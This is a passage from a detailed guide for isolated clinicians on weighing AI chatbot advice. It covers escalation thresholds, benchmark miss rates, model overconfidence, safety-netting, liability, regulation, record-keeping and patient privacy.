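The clinician should compare the actions in the two AI systems' plans, since the plans can differ on the diagnosis and still include the same test. She should consider any action that appears in only one plan, and if it is quick and harmless, she can usually do it.

One of the NOHARM cases shows a more serious disagreement. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, in which she turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She recovered and wanted to continue treatment. Her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel that dose, contact her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction. Wu and colleagues present the first answer as the stronger one, but a family doctor might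 not know which to believe. The doctor can see from the disagreement that the next dose is the dangerous step, and she has two weeks to put it on hold and reach the oncologist without having to choose between the answers herself.

A third model is a poor tiebreaker when two disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a wrong answer could easily win the vote. Medicine may be different, but the clinician would do better to find the fact the two answers depend on and check it in a guideline or by examining the patient again. If she can't settle a disagreement about something dangerous, that is a reason to escalate.

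### When the answers agree

Matching answers should make her only slightly more confident. She still needs to compare the plan with her printed list of conditions not to miss, and to tell the patient what to watch for and when to come back.

A second model's answer can give a clinician a new reason to call someone, but she shouldn't treat it as a reason to cancel a call she had already decided to make. If she was worried enough about a feverish baby to want a pediatrician's opinion, she should still call even if two chatbots both suggest a cold, because neither has examined the baby.

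## When to escalate, and what to do when nobody is available

Calling a pediatrician about a feverish baby is an easy decision, because the call takes ten minutes and a missed infection could be fatal. The decision is harder when escalation means a night flight through bad weather for a patient who is probably fine. The clinician then has to set an escalation threshold, which is the probability of serious illness above which the flight is worthwhile.

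### Deriving the threshold

The standard method comes from Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. They asked when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease, but the reasoning also works for escalation. Let *M* be the cost of a missed escalation (failing to escalate a patient who needed it), *E* the cost of an over-escalation (escalating one who didn't), and *p* the probability that the patient has a serious condition:

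- Escalating is a mistake if the patient isn't seriously ill, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*.
- Not escalating is a mistake if the patient is seriously ill, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*.
- Escalating is better when (1 − *p*) × *E* < *p* × *M*, which means *p* > *E*/(*E* + *M*).

The threshold for escalating depends only on how much worse it is to miss a serious case than to escalate a harmless one. If a miss is seven times as bad, the clinician should escalate when the probability of a serious case exceeds 12.5%. If the transfer is a dangerous flight and a miss is only twice as bad as an unnecessary transfer, the threshold is about 33%.

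*M* measures how much escalation would help, which can differ greatly from how severe the disease is. It is small for a fatal disease that no hospital can treat and large for a twisted testicle, which surgery within hours can save.

Nobody can reliably tell a 10% risk from a 15% risk at the bedside. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) says that clinicians haven't used the threshold model widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. The model is more useful for working out what should change a decision, and in which direction, than for setting an exact cutoff.

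### How remoteness changes the threshold

In a city, an unnecessary escalation might mean a taxi fare and a few hours in a waiting room. In a remote place, the patient may spend four hours in an ambulance and then have no way home. Bad weather makes a flight more dangerous. If the only clinician has to travel with the patient, everyone else in the village goes without care until she returns. Suppose the village has a life-threatening emergency about once a month, and her presence would save three in ten of those patients. If she is away for a day, there is about a 1% chance that someone dies whom she would have saved (1/30 × 0.3).

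Some of these costs apply whether or not the patient is seriously ill, since the flight is dangerous either way. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a version of the formula that suits this situation. Adapted to a transfer, the threshold is *H*/(*R* × *D*). *D* is the chance that the disease kills the patient without hospital care, *R* is the share of those deaths that the hospital prevents, and *H* is the chance that the transfer causes a death. (This is the same formula as before, with *E* = *H* and *M* = *R* × *D* − *H*.) Here are the results with invented figures of 20% for *D* and 1% for *H*:

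- If the hospital prevents 80% of the deaths, the threshold is 1% / 16%, or about 6%.
- If a long delay cuts that to 25%, the threshold is 1% / 5%, or 20%.
- If the delay cuts it to 5%, the threshold is 1% / 1%, or 100%. The transfer is then no longer worthwhile even when the diagnosis is certain.

If the clinician's absence adds another 1% to *H*, each threshold doubles, and the first becomes 12.5%. She can avoid this increase if an ambulance crew can come for the patient.

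A long journey therefore raises the threshold for transfer, but it is not a reason to delay one. If a patient will benefit less from a transfer tomorrow, any transfer should happen today. If a storm will close the airstrip tonight for three days, the clinician has to compare transferring the patient now with three more days of care in the village.

The patient's own values matter too. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm by how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. A frail man of 88 who dreads dying far from home might give the harm of a transfer double weight, which would double his threshold.

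In spaceflight, escalating care can mean ending a mission early. In January 2026, four astronauts left the International Space Station a few weeks early because of a health risk to one of them, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *Four astronauts exit ISS in first-ever medical evacuation*. NASA's leaders wanted the patient to have a proper diagnosis and treatment on Earth, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, SpaceX conduct ‘medical evacuation’ Crew-11 return to Earth* (2026). Crews on the station can talk to doctors on the ground, so a lack of advice was presumably not the reason for the evacuation.

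### How often AI models miss a serious case

Clinicians who use AI advice in these decisions need to know how often it misses a serious illness and how often it raises a false alarm. The most recent figures come from *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark released on 1 October by Cortico, which builds clinical software. *MedSafe-Dx* tested 20 models on 900 invented patients, 640 with evidence of a dangerous condition and 260 without.

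Each model received the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, then listed up to five diagnoses and could flag one as concerning. Cortico counted a flag for a serious condition as advice to escalate. Escalation meant a test that a general practice can't do, a same-day referral, or an urgent pathway such as a two-week cancer referral.

| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
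| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The first five models had the best overall scores, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The last two matter to clinicians with poor connections, who can download them and run them offline. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, but it missed half of the serious cases. A clinician who switches to a small offline model when the connection fails shouldn't assume that its advice is as safe as her usual chatbot's.

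The averages also hide large differences between diseases. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each missed 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 cases, all of them sarcoidosis or cluster headache. Only the Llama models missed any cases of heart attack, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) or anaphylaxis. False alarms were most common for swollen limbs and bronchitis.

Cortico discloses serious weaknesses in the benchmark. AI models wrote the reference that Cortico used to validate its answer key, and two of them, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, rank in the top five. Cortico also drafted its rules with help from Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked first. These models may have scored well partly because the key reflects their judgement. Clinicians are still checking the key.

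Cortico also set aside cases in which the right answer was unclear, about a quarter of the adults in the source data. In an audit, 27.0% of the models' answers on these cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on the others. The real miss rate is therefore probably higher than 2% for the ambiguous patients a clinician is most likely to ask about. The 58-year-old woman with a new headache is one example. Cortico considered a rule for giant cell arteritis but left it out.

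Techcouver (2026) reported that in an earlier version of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best diagnostic score (87.2%) and the worst safety score (62.4%). For that version's answer key, Cortico had rated the danger of each disease rather than of each patient. Cortico then audited 150 cases against a new reference. The reference gave an answer for 142 of them, and the old labels differed from it in 37. An accurate model can still be unsafe, but these disagreements make the ranking weak evidence of that.

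### What a flag is worth

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits, and 5% of the patients are seriously ill. The 5% is an assumption, and the true share varies a great deal between clinics. With a model that misses 2% of serious cases and flags 28% of the others:

- Of the 50 seriously ill patients, the model flags 49.
- Of the 950 others, it flags 266.
- That makes 315 flags, of which 49 (about 16%) are real.
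- Of the 685 patients without a flag, one is seriously ill.

A 16% risk is just above the 12.5% threshold and well below the 33% one. The total cost of the mistakes shows what this means in practice. Here the cost of one over-escalation is 1, and the cost of a miss is either 7 or 2:

| Policy | Total cost if a miss costs 7 | Total cost if a miss costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate every flagged patient | 7 + 266 = 273 | 2 + 266 = 268 |
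| Escalate nobody | 350 | 100 |
| Escalate everybody | 950 | 950 |

Where transfer is dangerous, transferring every flagged patient would do more harm than transferring no one. Even where transfer is fairly safe, the benefit of doing this is modest. Cortico took the 7:1 ratio in its scoring from triage research, which tolerates about 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage, and nobody measured the actual harm of each mistake.

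A flag also deserves more weight in some patients than in others. A model with these error rates is 3.5 times as likely to flag a patient who is seriously ill as one who is not (98% / 28%), so a flag multiplies the odds of serious illness by 3.5. For a patient's risk to reach 12.5% after a flag, it must have been about 4% beforehand, and to reach 33% it must have been 12.5%. A flag may be enough to justify a flight for a 70-year-old smoker with chest pain, but it almost never is for a student with a sore throat.

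A clinician who sees 30 patients a day would get nine or ten flags. She can't send that many people to hospital, so a flag should usually lead to a quick check first. The National Academies explain that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment. In their example, the probability is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, so the test would rarely change the treatment.

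A better test can sort the flagged patients quite well. Suppose a test is abnormal in 90% of seriously ill patients and 10% of the others. Among the 315 flagged patients, about 71 would have an abnormal result, and 62% of these would be seriously ill. Of the 244 with a normal result, five (2%) would be seriously ill. The 62% is clearly above both thresholds and the 2% is clearly below them, but the five seriously ill patients with normal results would still need follow-up.

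The table below shows how to respond to a flag. The 2% threshold is based on treating a miss as about 50 times as bad as a wasted check.

| Next step | Threshold | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the examination, do a bedside test or telephone a colleague | About 2% | Do it for every flagged patient |
| Send the patient by road for hospital tests | 12.5% | Send the patient unless the quick check clearly lowers the risk |
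| Arrange a dangerous flight | 33% | Fly only if the patient was already at high risk or the quick check raises the risk |

Urgency matters as well as probability, since a flag for possible cancer may call for a referral within two weeks but not a flight. Sometimes even the quick check wastes time. Pauker and Kassirer's model has an upper threshold above which the doctor should treat without further testing. A man with tearing chest pain and a weak pulse in one arm is probably above the equivalent threshold for escalation.

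### Triggers to fix in advance

Clinicians can do this arithmetic beforehand, since they won't do it with a patient waiting. They can then use the results to make a short card that lists each trigger and the step to take.

The card should start with red flags, which are findings that call for escalation whatever the AI's answer. Cortico's rules are useful examples because each cites a guideline or a validated clinical rule. They include black stools or vomited blood, coughing up blood at age 40 or over, headache with weakness of the face or a limb, and swelling of one leg in a patient with cancer or recent surgery. The clinician should follow her national guideline where it differs.

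This rule applies even when the AI has good benchmark results, because it may miss more of the serious cases that resemble the current patient's. Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 30% chance that her patient is seriously ill, and the AI raises no flag. If the AI misses only 2% of serious cases, the risk falls to about 1%, and she could reasonably cancel the transfer. But if it misses half of the cases like this one, the risk falls only to about 23%, and the patient should still go by road.

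She can't know which miss rate applies to her patient. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public. The chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed immediate emergency care. It did better when the case included vital signs or laboratory results. The calculation also treats the AI's opinion as new evidence, although that opinion is based on the same history that made the clinician worry. The AI's answer, like a second model's, can therefore add an escalation to her plan but never remove one that a red flag requires.

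Disagreement between the clinician and the AI is another useful trigger. If either thinks the patient isn't safe to go home, she should at least repeat the examination or call someone. This works only if the AI gives an independent answer. Cortico tested seven models with and without a harmless working diagnosis from the clinician and found no consistent effect on their escalations, which is more encouraging than the earlier results on misleading notes. However, it tried only one wording and could have missed a moderate effect on a single model, so leaving her diagnosis out of the first prompt is still an easy precaution.

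The next trigger is failure to improve by a set time. When the clinician starts a treatment, she writes down what should have changed and by when, such as "breathing below 40 a minute by six o'clock, or I call the hospital". This catches illnesses that looked harmless at first, including those that she and the AI both got wrong. A chatbot's answer usually reflects a single moment. *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis* (Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current systems for often treating diagnosis as a one-shot prediction, without safeguards against missing a dangerous alternative. A deadline makes the clinician reassess the patient even if nobody has thought of the alternative yet.

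The card should also include decisions she can't undo, some of which will already be on her list of decisions not to make on AI advice alone. Letting the last boat leave before a storm is one such decision, although it doesn't feel like one. An hour before the boat leaves, she should review every patient who might need it.

### Why a model's confidence is a weak trigger

Clinicians can rely on the AI's apparent confidence to decide when to escalate only if the model is well calibrated. For example, when a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most medical benchmarks rarely test calibration.

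Studies that test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy mostly find overconfidence. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-5 was the only model with fairly good calibration, and it slightly understated its accuracy. GPT-4o was overconfident even when the question contained stronger signs of uncertainty. A model from Mistral was right about half the time but gave confidence ratings close to 100%. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.12, and Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers.

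*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports that GPT-4o got 71 of 237 exam questions wrong, but rated its confidence below 8 out of 10 on only five answers, four of which were wrong. A clinician who used confidence below 8 as the trigger for escalating would have had one false alarm but missed 67 of the 71 errors. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to recheck an answer, but there is little reason to skip the check when the model is confident.

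Newer models' stated confidence may be more reliable, as the GPT-5 result suggests, and most of these studies used models that are now old. Small models' stated confidence seems especially unreliable. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of two small models did not meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every model tested, including the larger ones, was overconfident on questions about medical images.

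The probabilities a model assigns to the words it produces are a somewhat better guide than its stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that they were better calibrated in every model tested. But the difference was small for GPT-4o, and chatbot apps don't usually display these probabilities.

Even a perfectly calibrated model could mislead a clinician who asks for its confidence in a diagnosis. If it gives a 90% probability that calf pain is a muscle strain, most of the remaining 10% might be a blood clot, which is enough to justify an ultrasound. If it gives only a 50% probability that a child has one harmless virus because another harmless virus is also likely, the risk is low. The decision to escalate depends on the probability of a serious condition, so the clinician should ask which dangerous conditions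 still fit and what would rule them out.

### When there is no contact at all

A ship's medic three days from port may have no working radio, and a winter storm can cut off a polar station. Clinicians in these situations cannot escalate, but they can use the same formula to decide whether to treat, which is what Pauker and Kassirer designed it for.

The medic starts with the most dangerous plausible condition she can treat. If a crewman has a fever, a severe headache and a stiff neck, he may have bacterial meningitis, which can kill within hours. An antibiotic injection is unlikely to harm him if he isn't allergic. If failing to treat meningitis is 50 times as bad as giving an unnecessary injection, she should give it when the probability of meningitis exceeds about 2%, even if a chatbot correctly says that influenza is more likely.

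The same reasoning can count against treatment. A strong blood thinner might save a patient with a clot in the lung but kill one with a bleeding ulcer, so the clinician needs to be much surer of the diagnosis before she gives it. If two plans seem about equally promising, she should choose the one she can reverse. If she suspects appendicitis, she can give fluids and antibiotics and stop them if she turns out to be wrong, but she can't undo an operation she isn't trained to perform.

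She also sets alarms for examining the patient again. Each time, she records the same few findings, such as pulse, temperature, breathing rate and where the pain is, and compares them with the last set. If she has an offline AI model, she can enter the new findings in a fresh chat. Before each interval, she decides what change would make her switch treatment.

A clinician at sea who has lost radio contact should record what she found, the most dangerous condition she considered, the AI's advice, and why she followed or rejected it. These notes help her notice when an assumption is no longer true. Once the radio works again, she can read them to a doctor ashore, who will need to know how the patient was earlier as well as now.

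Ship's officers without medical training need to be even more careful with a chatbot. Ranji describes another study in which a language model gave accurate advice on written cases by itself but did much worse when members of the public described the problem to it. They left out information or misread its answers. A printed sheet of questions could reduce the omissions.

### Safety-netting

Safety-netting means telling the patient what to watch for and when and how to return, and arranging follow-up. It is the main protection for patients whom every other check has wrongly cleared, including the one in 685 in the worked example and the five whose follow-up test was falsely normal.

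"Come back if you get worse" is too vague to be much use. A doctor sending home a man with calf pain might tell him that it is probably a strain, but that he should return the same day if the leg swells, and call an ambulance if he becomes short of breath or has chest pain. She would then ask him to repeat this in his own words, give it to him in writing, and arrange to phone him the next morning. An AI model can draft or translate the instructions, but she should check the warning signs against a guideline. If she can't read the translation, someone who knows the language should check it.

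The plan also has to be one the patient can follow. A mother who lives four hours away by boat can't bring her child back at midnight, so the clinician might ask them to stay in the village overnight. If a patient has no phone, the clinician can agree on a time for him to return even if he feels better. At sea, a patient may be too ill to ask for help, so the medic can ask a cabin mate to wake him every few hours and fetch her if he is confused or hard to rouse.

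### A medical assistant for astronauts

A crew on the way to Mars could not evacuate anyone. TechRadar's *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* quotes Google's Jim Kelly as saying that a question and its answer could take up to 44 minutes to travel between the crew and Earth. Advice on a rash can wait that long, but a crewmate who has stopped breathing would die before the answer arrived.

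Google and NASA have been testing an AI system called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant since 2025. Kelly (2025) wrote in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* that the two organizations had tried it on "a wide range of medical scenarios" and that early results showed promise for reliable diagnoses. The published evidence is thin. Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision*, presented just three cases, in which three physicians scored the assistant as they would a trainee in a clinical exam. It got 74% for flank pain, 80% for ear pain and 88% for an ankle injury. These exam marks don't measure how often the assistant was right.

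According to the abstract for the same presentation, on NASA's reports server, the assistant did better on diagnosis than on treatment and had some trouble with complex cases. Both weaknesses are worrying for a crew that can't reach a doctor, because the crew would have to carry out the treatment itself.

The team built that version on Llama 3.1, which comes in three sizes. The smallest missed half of the serious cases in MedSafe-Dx, although NASA's long instructions and a larger size could make a big difference. Red Hat, which supplies software for the project, says researchers are now running the assistant offline on a ground-based copy of a computer aboard the space station.

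The assistant's most promising feature may be its help with examinations, because a scan gives the crew new information. In a May 2026 presentation, NASA reported that AI guidance had helped a crew use a handheld ultrasound scanner during a simulated mission. NASA still called the assistant a proof of concept. Google is also developing a robot to fetch the scanner. TechRadar reports that the robot found and moved a medical bag in 85% of early laboratory trials.

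Ejenta's *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* raises the further problem that the medical officer may be the patient. The same could happen to a ship's medic or a village's only doctor. A clinician who works alone can prepare by showing one other person where she keeps the emergency folder and how to call for help, and telling them which drugs she is allergic to.

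## Legal responsibility, patient data and the upkeep of skill

A village doctor who follows a chatbot's advice will usually have to justify the decision herself if the patient is harmed. People who rely on the clinician's own checks mostly accept this, because she examined the patient and chose what to do. Those who want better software or an available colleague object that one tired person is then blamed for errors most people would miss. They have a point, since in trials even physicians trained to spot an AI system's mistakes accepted many of them.

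### Clinician, developer and employer

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Courts increasingly ask what a competent physician would have done in the same circumstances with the same knowledge and resources. This standard helps a doctor who had no CT scanner, but it could also hurt her, because a lawyer might argue that an AI system was one of her resources and that she should have consulted it.

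An employer is commonly liable for its staff's negligence and may also be at fault for choosing a bad tool. A developer may be liable for a defective product, but the patient has to prove the defect, and chatbot companies often tell users not to rely on their products for medical decisions. Claims against developers may become easier in the EU under its revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and which member states must apply from December 2026.

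Huang and colleagues consider liability largely unresolved, and a more acute problem in rural areas, where clinicians have less access to lawyers, ethics boards and data managers. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

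A clinician who owns the practice also takes on the employer's share of responsibility. She chose the tool, accepted its terms and set the length of appointments, and she may have to answer for a nurse who follows the tool's advice. She should ask her insurer in writing whether her policy covers her and her staff for decisions made with AI, including general chatbots.

It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party controls, though the law does not yet divide it this neatly. The clinician controls whether she examines the patient and whether she uses the tool for a suitable question, but she can't prevent an error that a careful colleague in her position would also have missed, or set up a telephone line to a specialist that her health authority never funded.

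### When American decision support escapes device regulation

A US law from 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals such as an ECG tracing.
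2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing her judgment.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that lists the possible causes of a headache from typed notes could qualify, but a function that interprets a photograph of a rash could not. Functions that make recommendations to patients or caregivers don't qualify either, and a ship's officer with no medical training might not count as a health care professional. These criteria determine how the FDA treats the software, not whether a clinician may use it or would be negligent in doing so.

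To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA (2026) recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the software, including the data used. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected patient information. A clinician can look for both when choosing a tool.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that language models fail this criterion. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not reflect how it reached the answer. Its citations can be invented, or real but irrelevant. These are good reasons to distrust a model's explanations, but doctors can still review some recommendations without them. For example, a doctor can read the guideline on methotrexate and judge whether the advice is sound without knowing how the software arrived at it.

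To check the basis for an AI tool's advice, a clinician needs time, a working connection and enough knowledge to judge what she reads, and isolation can deprive her of all three. A village doctor who can't pass an unfamiliar heart problem to a cardiologist, as a hospital doctor can, could read the whole basis for the advice and still not notice that it doesn't fit her patient.

### Urgent decisions

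The FDA considers that software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. In its examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of heart problems from ordinary clinical data can avoid device requirements, unless it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The agency makes a similar distinction between choosing a care pathway for chronic back pain and choosing one for back pain after an injury.

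The FDA's 2022 guidance dealt with urgent decisions under the third criterion, and the revised guidance moves them to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that this leaves the overall approach unchanged and that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". A decision about a feverish baby at closing time might qualify, but it is hard to be sure.

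The rule depends on what the developer intends the software for. A clinician could be using an exempt product meant for unhurried decisions when a patient arrives with chest pain. The rule doesn't prohibit her from using it for that patient, but the FDA's reasoning about time still applies fully. She should read the intended-use statement before she needs the tool, and note on her emergency card which urgent questions it isn't meant for.

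The FDA may change its approach to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA press release, 2026). According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the approach in the paper would grade risk by how much a device does on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It would treat devices under continuous clinician supervision differently from autonomous ones. If regulators adopt that approach, they should also consider whether anyone else is available to catch the supervising clinician's mistakes.

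The paper also raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the product built on it, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring the model would help a clinician whose medical app gets worse because its supplier switched models. For now, the paper is only for discussion and doesn't change any requirements.

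### Human oversight in Europe

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organizations that use such a system must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

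A solo practice owner would have to assign the oversight to herself. She has the authority to overrule the software, but nobody else in the practice can judge whether she has the competence or the time. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose probably falls outside these duties, so the Act may do little for a doctor who uses a free one.

### What professional bodies expect

Medical regulators leave most of the responsibility with the clinician. In 2024 guidance, the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for how they respond to AI advice and recommends that they document their reasons for departing from it. It also warns that physicians who follow the advice without a rationale of their own may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

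Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, expects practitioners to apply their own judgment to AI output even when the national device regulator has approved the tool. Britain's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI and tells them to work within their competence. Staying within their competence is difficult for a ship's medic, who can't refer a patient elsewhere while at sea.

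### How mock jurors judge a doctor

The evidence on blame comes mainly from experiments. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

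Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so physicians' opinions carry much of the weight there that jurors' opinions carry in the United States. A higher rating means that participants thought the decision more reasonable:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
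|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

All the groups rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. But a doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave an unusual one, so this comparison mixes two departures. Comparing doctors who gave the *same* dose isolates the effect of having the AI's support:

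- In 2020, US adults rated the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it (5.77 − 4.55). The nonstandard dose also gained 1.22 points (5.09 − 3.87).
- In 2023, the AI's support added only 0.42 points for either dose (5.45 − 5.03 and 5.16 − 4.74).

Participants in 2023 still gave doctors some credit for following the AI, but only about a third as much as in the earlier study. Opinions may have changed, or the two samples may have differed. Both studies excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks, including nearly half of the American participants in the later study.

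Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were statistically equivalent. This is convincing for the American sample, where the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.36 points. For the German physicians it runs from −0.12 to 0.67, so they might favor accepting nonstandard advice by almost as much as they favored accepting standard advice (0.72 points).

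These ratings are a limited guide for a clinician working alone. The AI system in the story was a routine hospital tool, and jurors might be harsher on a doctor who followed a free chatbot on her phone. Participants heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate. The experiments also didn't include a doctor who acted without AI advice, so they can't show whether consulting an AI system raises or lowers the risk of being found liable.

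Overruling an AI system may look unreasonable afterwards, but that is no reason for a clinician to follow advice she believes will hurt the patient. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm.

### What to record

The clinician's best protection is a note, made at the time, of what she knew and why she acted. It belongs in the patient's record and can be short. For the woman of 58 with a new headache, it might look like this:

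| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Causes of a new headache at 58, with jaw pain on chewing? |
| Advice | Rule out giant cell arteritis today; blood tests and steroids |
| Model and version | Product, model and version, 6 October, 14:20 |
| Decision | Took blood, started steroids, telephoned the hospital |
| Reason | Artery at the temple is tender, and waiting could cost her sight |

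If the app doesn't display the model's version, the clinician can record the product name, date and time instead. For a high-stakes case, she should also save the full answer in the patient's record, since asking again may not reproduce it and she could lose the chat history if she changes products. If she corrects the note later, she adds a dated line and leaves the original text unchanged.

For a routine case, a one-line note is enough, such as "AI suggested adding a malaria test; done, negative". Recording the reason matters most when the clinician disagrees with the AI. "Ignored AI advice" would look bad in court, whereas "AI advised amoxicillin; patient had a severe reaction to penicillin in 2019" shows why she rejected the advice.

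A clinician may reasonably worry that a lawyer will use these notes against her. A similar worry helped keep the submarine corpsmen from reporting most of their cases. But without notes she would have to reconstruct her reasoning years later, when everyone knows how the case turned out.

A doctor may also have to tell patients when AI wrote a message. A California law described by Huang and colleagues requires a disclaimer on AI-generated clinical messages. The law exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed, so a doctor who checks the AI's instructions before giving them to a patient should not need the disclaimer.

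### Patient details in a free app

When a clinician types a patient's story into a free chatbot, the text goes to a company's servers. Depending on the terms and settings, the company may store it, let staff read it or use it to train new models. A copy may remain in the chat history on the clinician's phone, where family or a thief could find it. Many of the Heidelberg trainees used their own devices in this way.

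In the United States, a company that handles identifiable patient information for a clinic ordinarily has to sign a contract under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Free chatbots generally come without one. In Europe, the owner of a practice is usually legally responsible for its patients' data, so she can't assume someone else has checked the app.

In a small place, leaving out a patient's name is not enough to hide their identity. Suppose a village has 800 people, spread evenly over 80 years of age. About ten people are 58, and about five of them are women. A clinician who describes a patient as a 58-year-old woman who teaches at the school has probably identified her. A photograph can also identify a patient through a tattoo or the location stored in the file.

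The practical remedies are mostly cheap:

- Use a product whose company signs a health privacy contract and agrees not to train models on the clinic's data.
- If only a consumer app is available, turn off training and chat history, and never enter identifiable details. These settings reduce the risk but don't replace a contract.
- Leave out the village, occupation, exact dates and anything unusual that the question doesn't depend on. "A woman in her late fifties" is often precise enough.
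- Keep the age and weight of a child who needs a dose, because removing them could make the advice dangerous.
- Use a separate, locked device for work, and delete photographs from it once they are in the patient's record.

An offline model keeps the text on the clinician's own computer, but small ones can miss many more of the serious cases. They may therefore be suitable for rewording a referral letter but not for assessing chest pain.

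Therapists have a harder problem, because the details that identify a client are often what the session is about. A therapist can ask how to treat panic attacks after a bereavement without describing the funeral. If the question makes no sense without the client's story, she should disguise the client's identity and take the question to her consultation group rather than a free app.

### Whether skills fade

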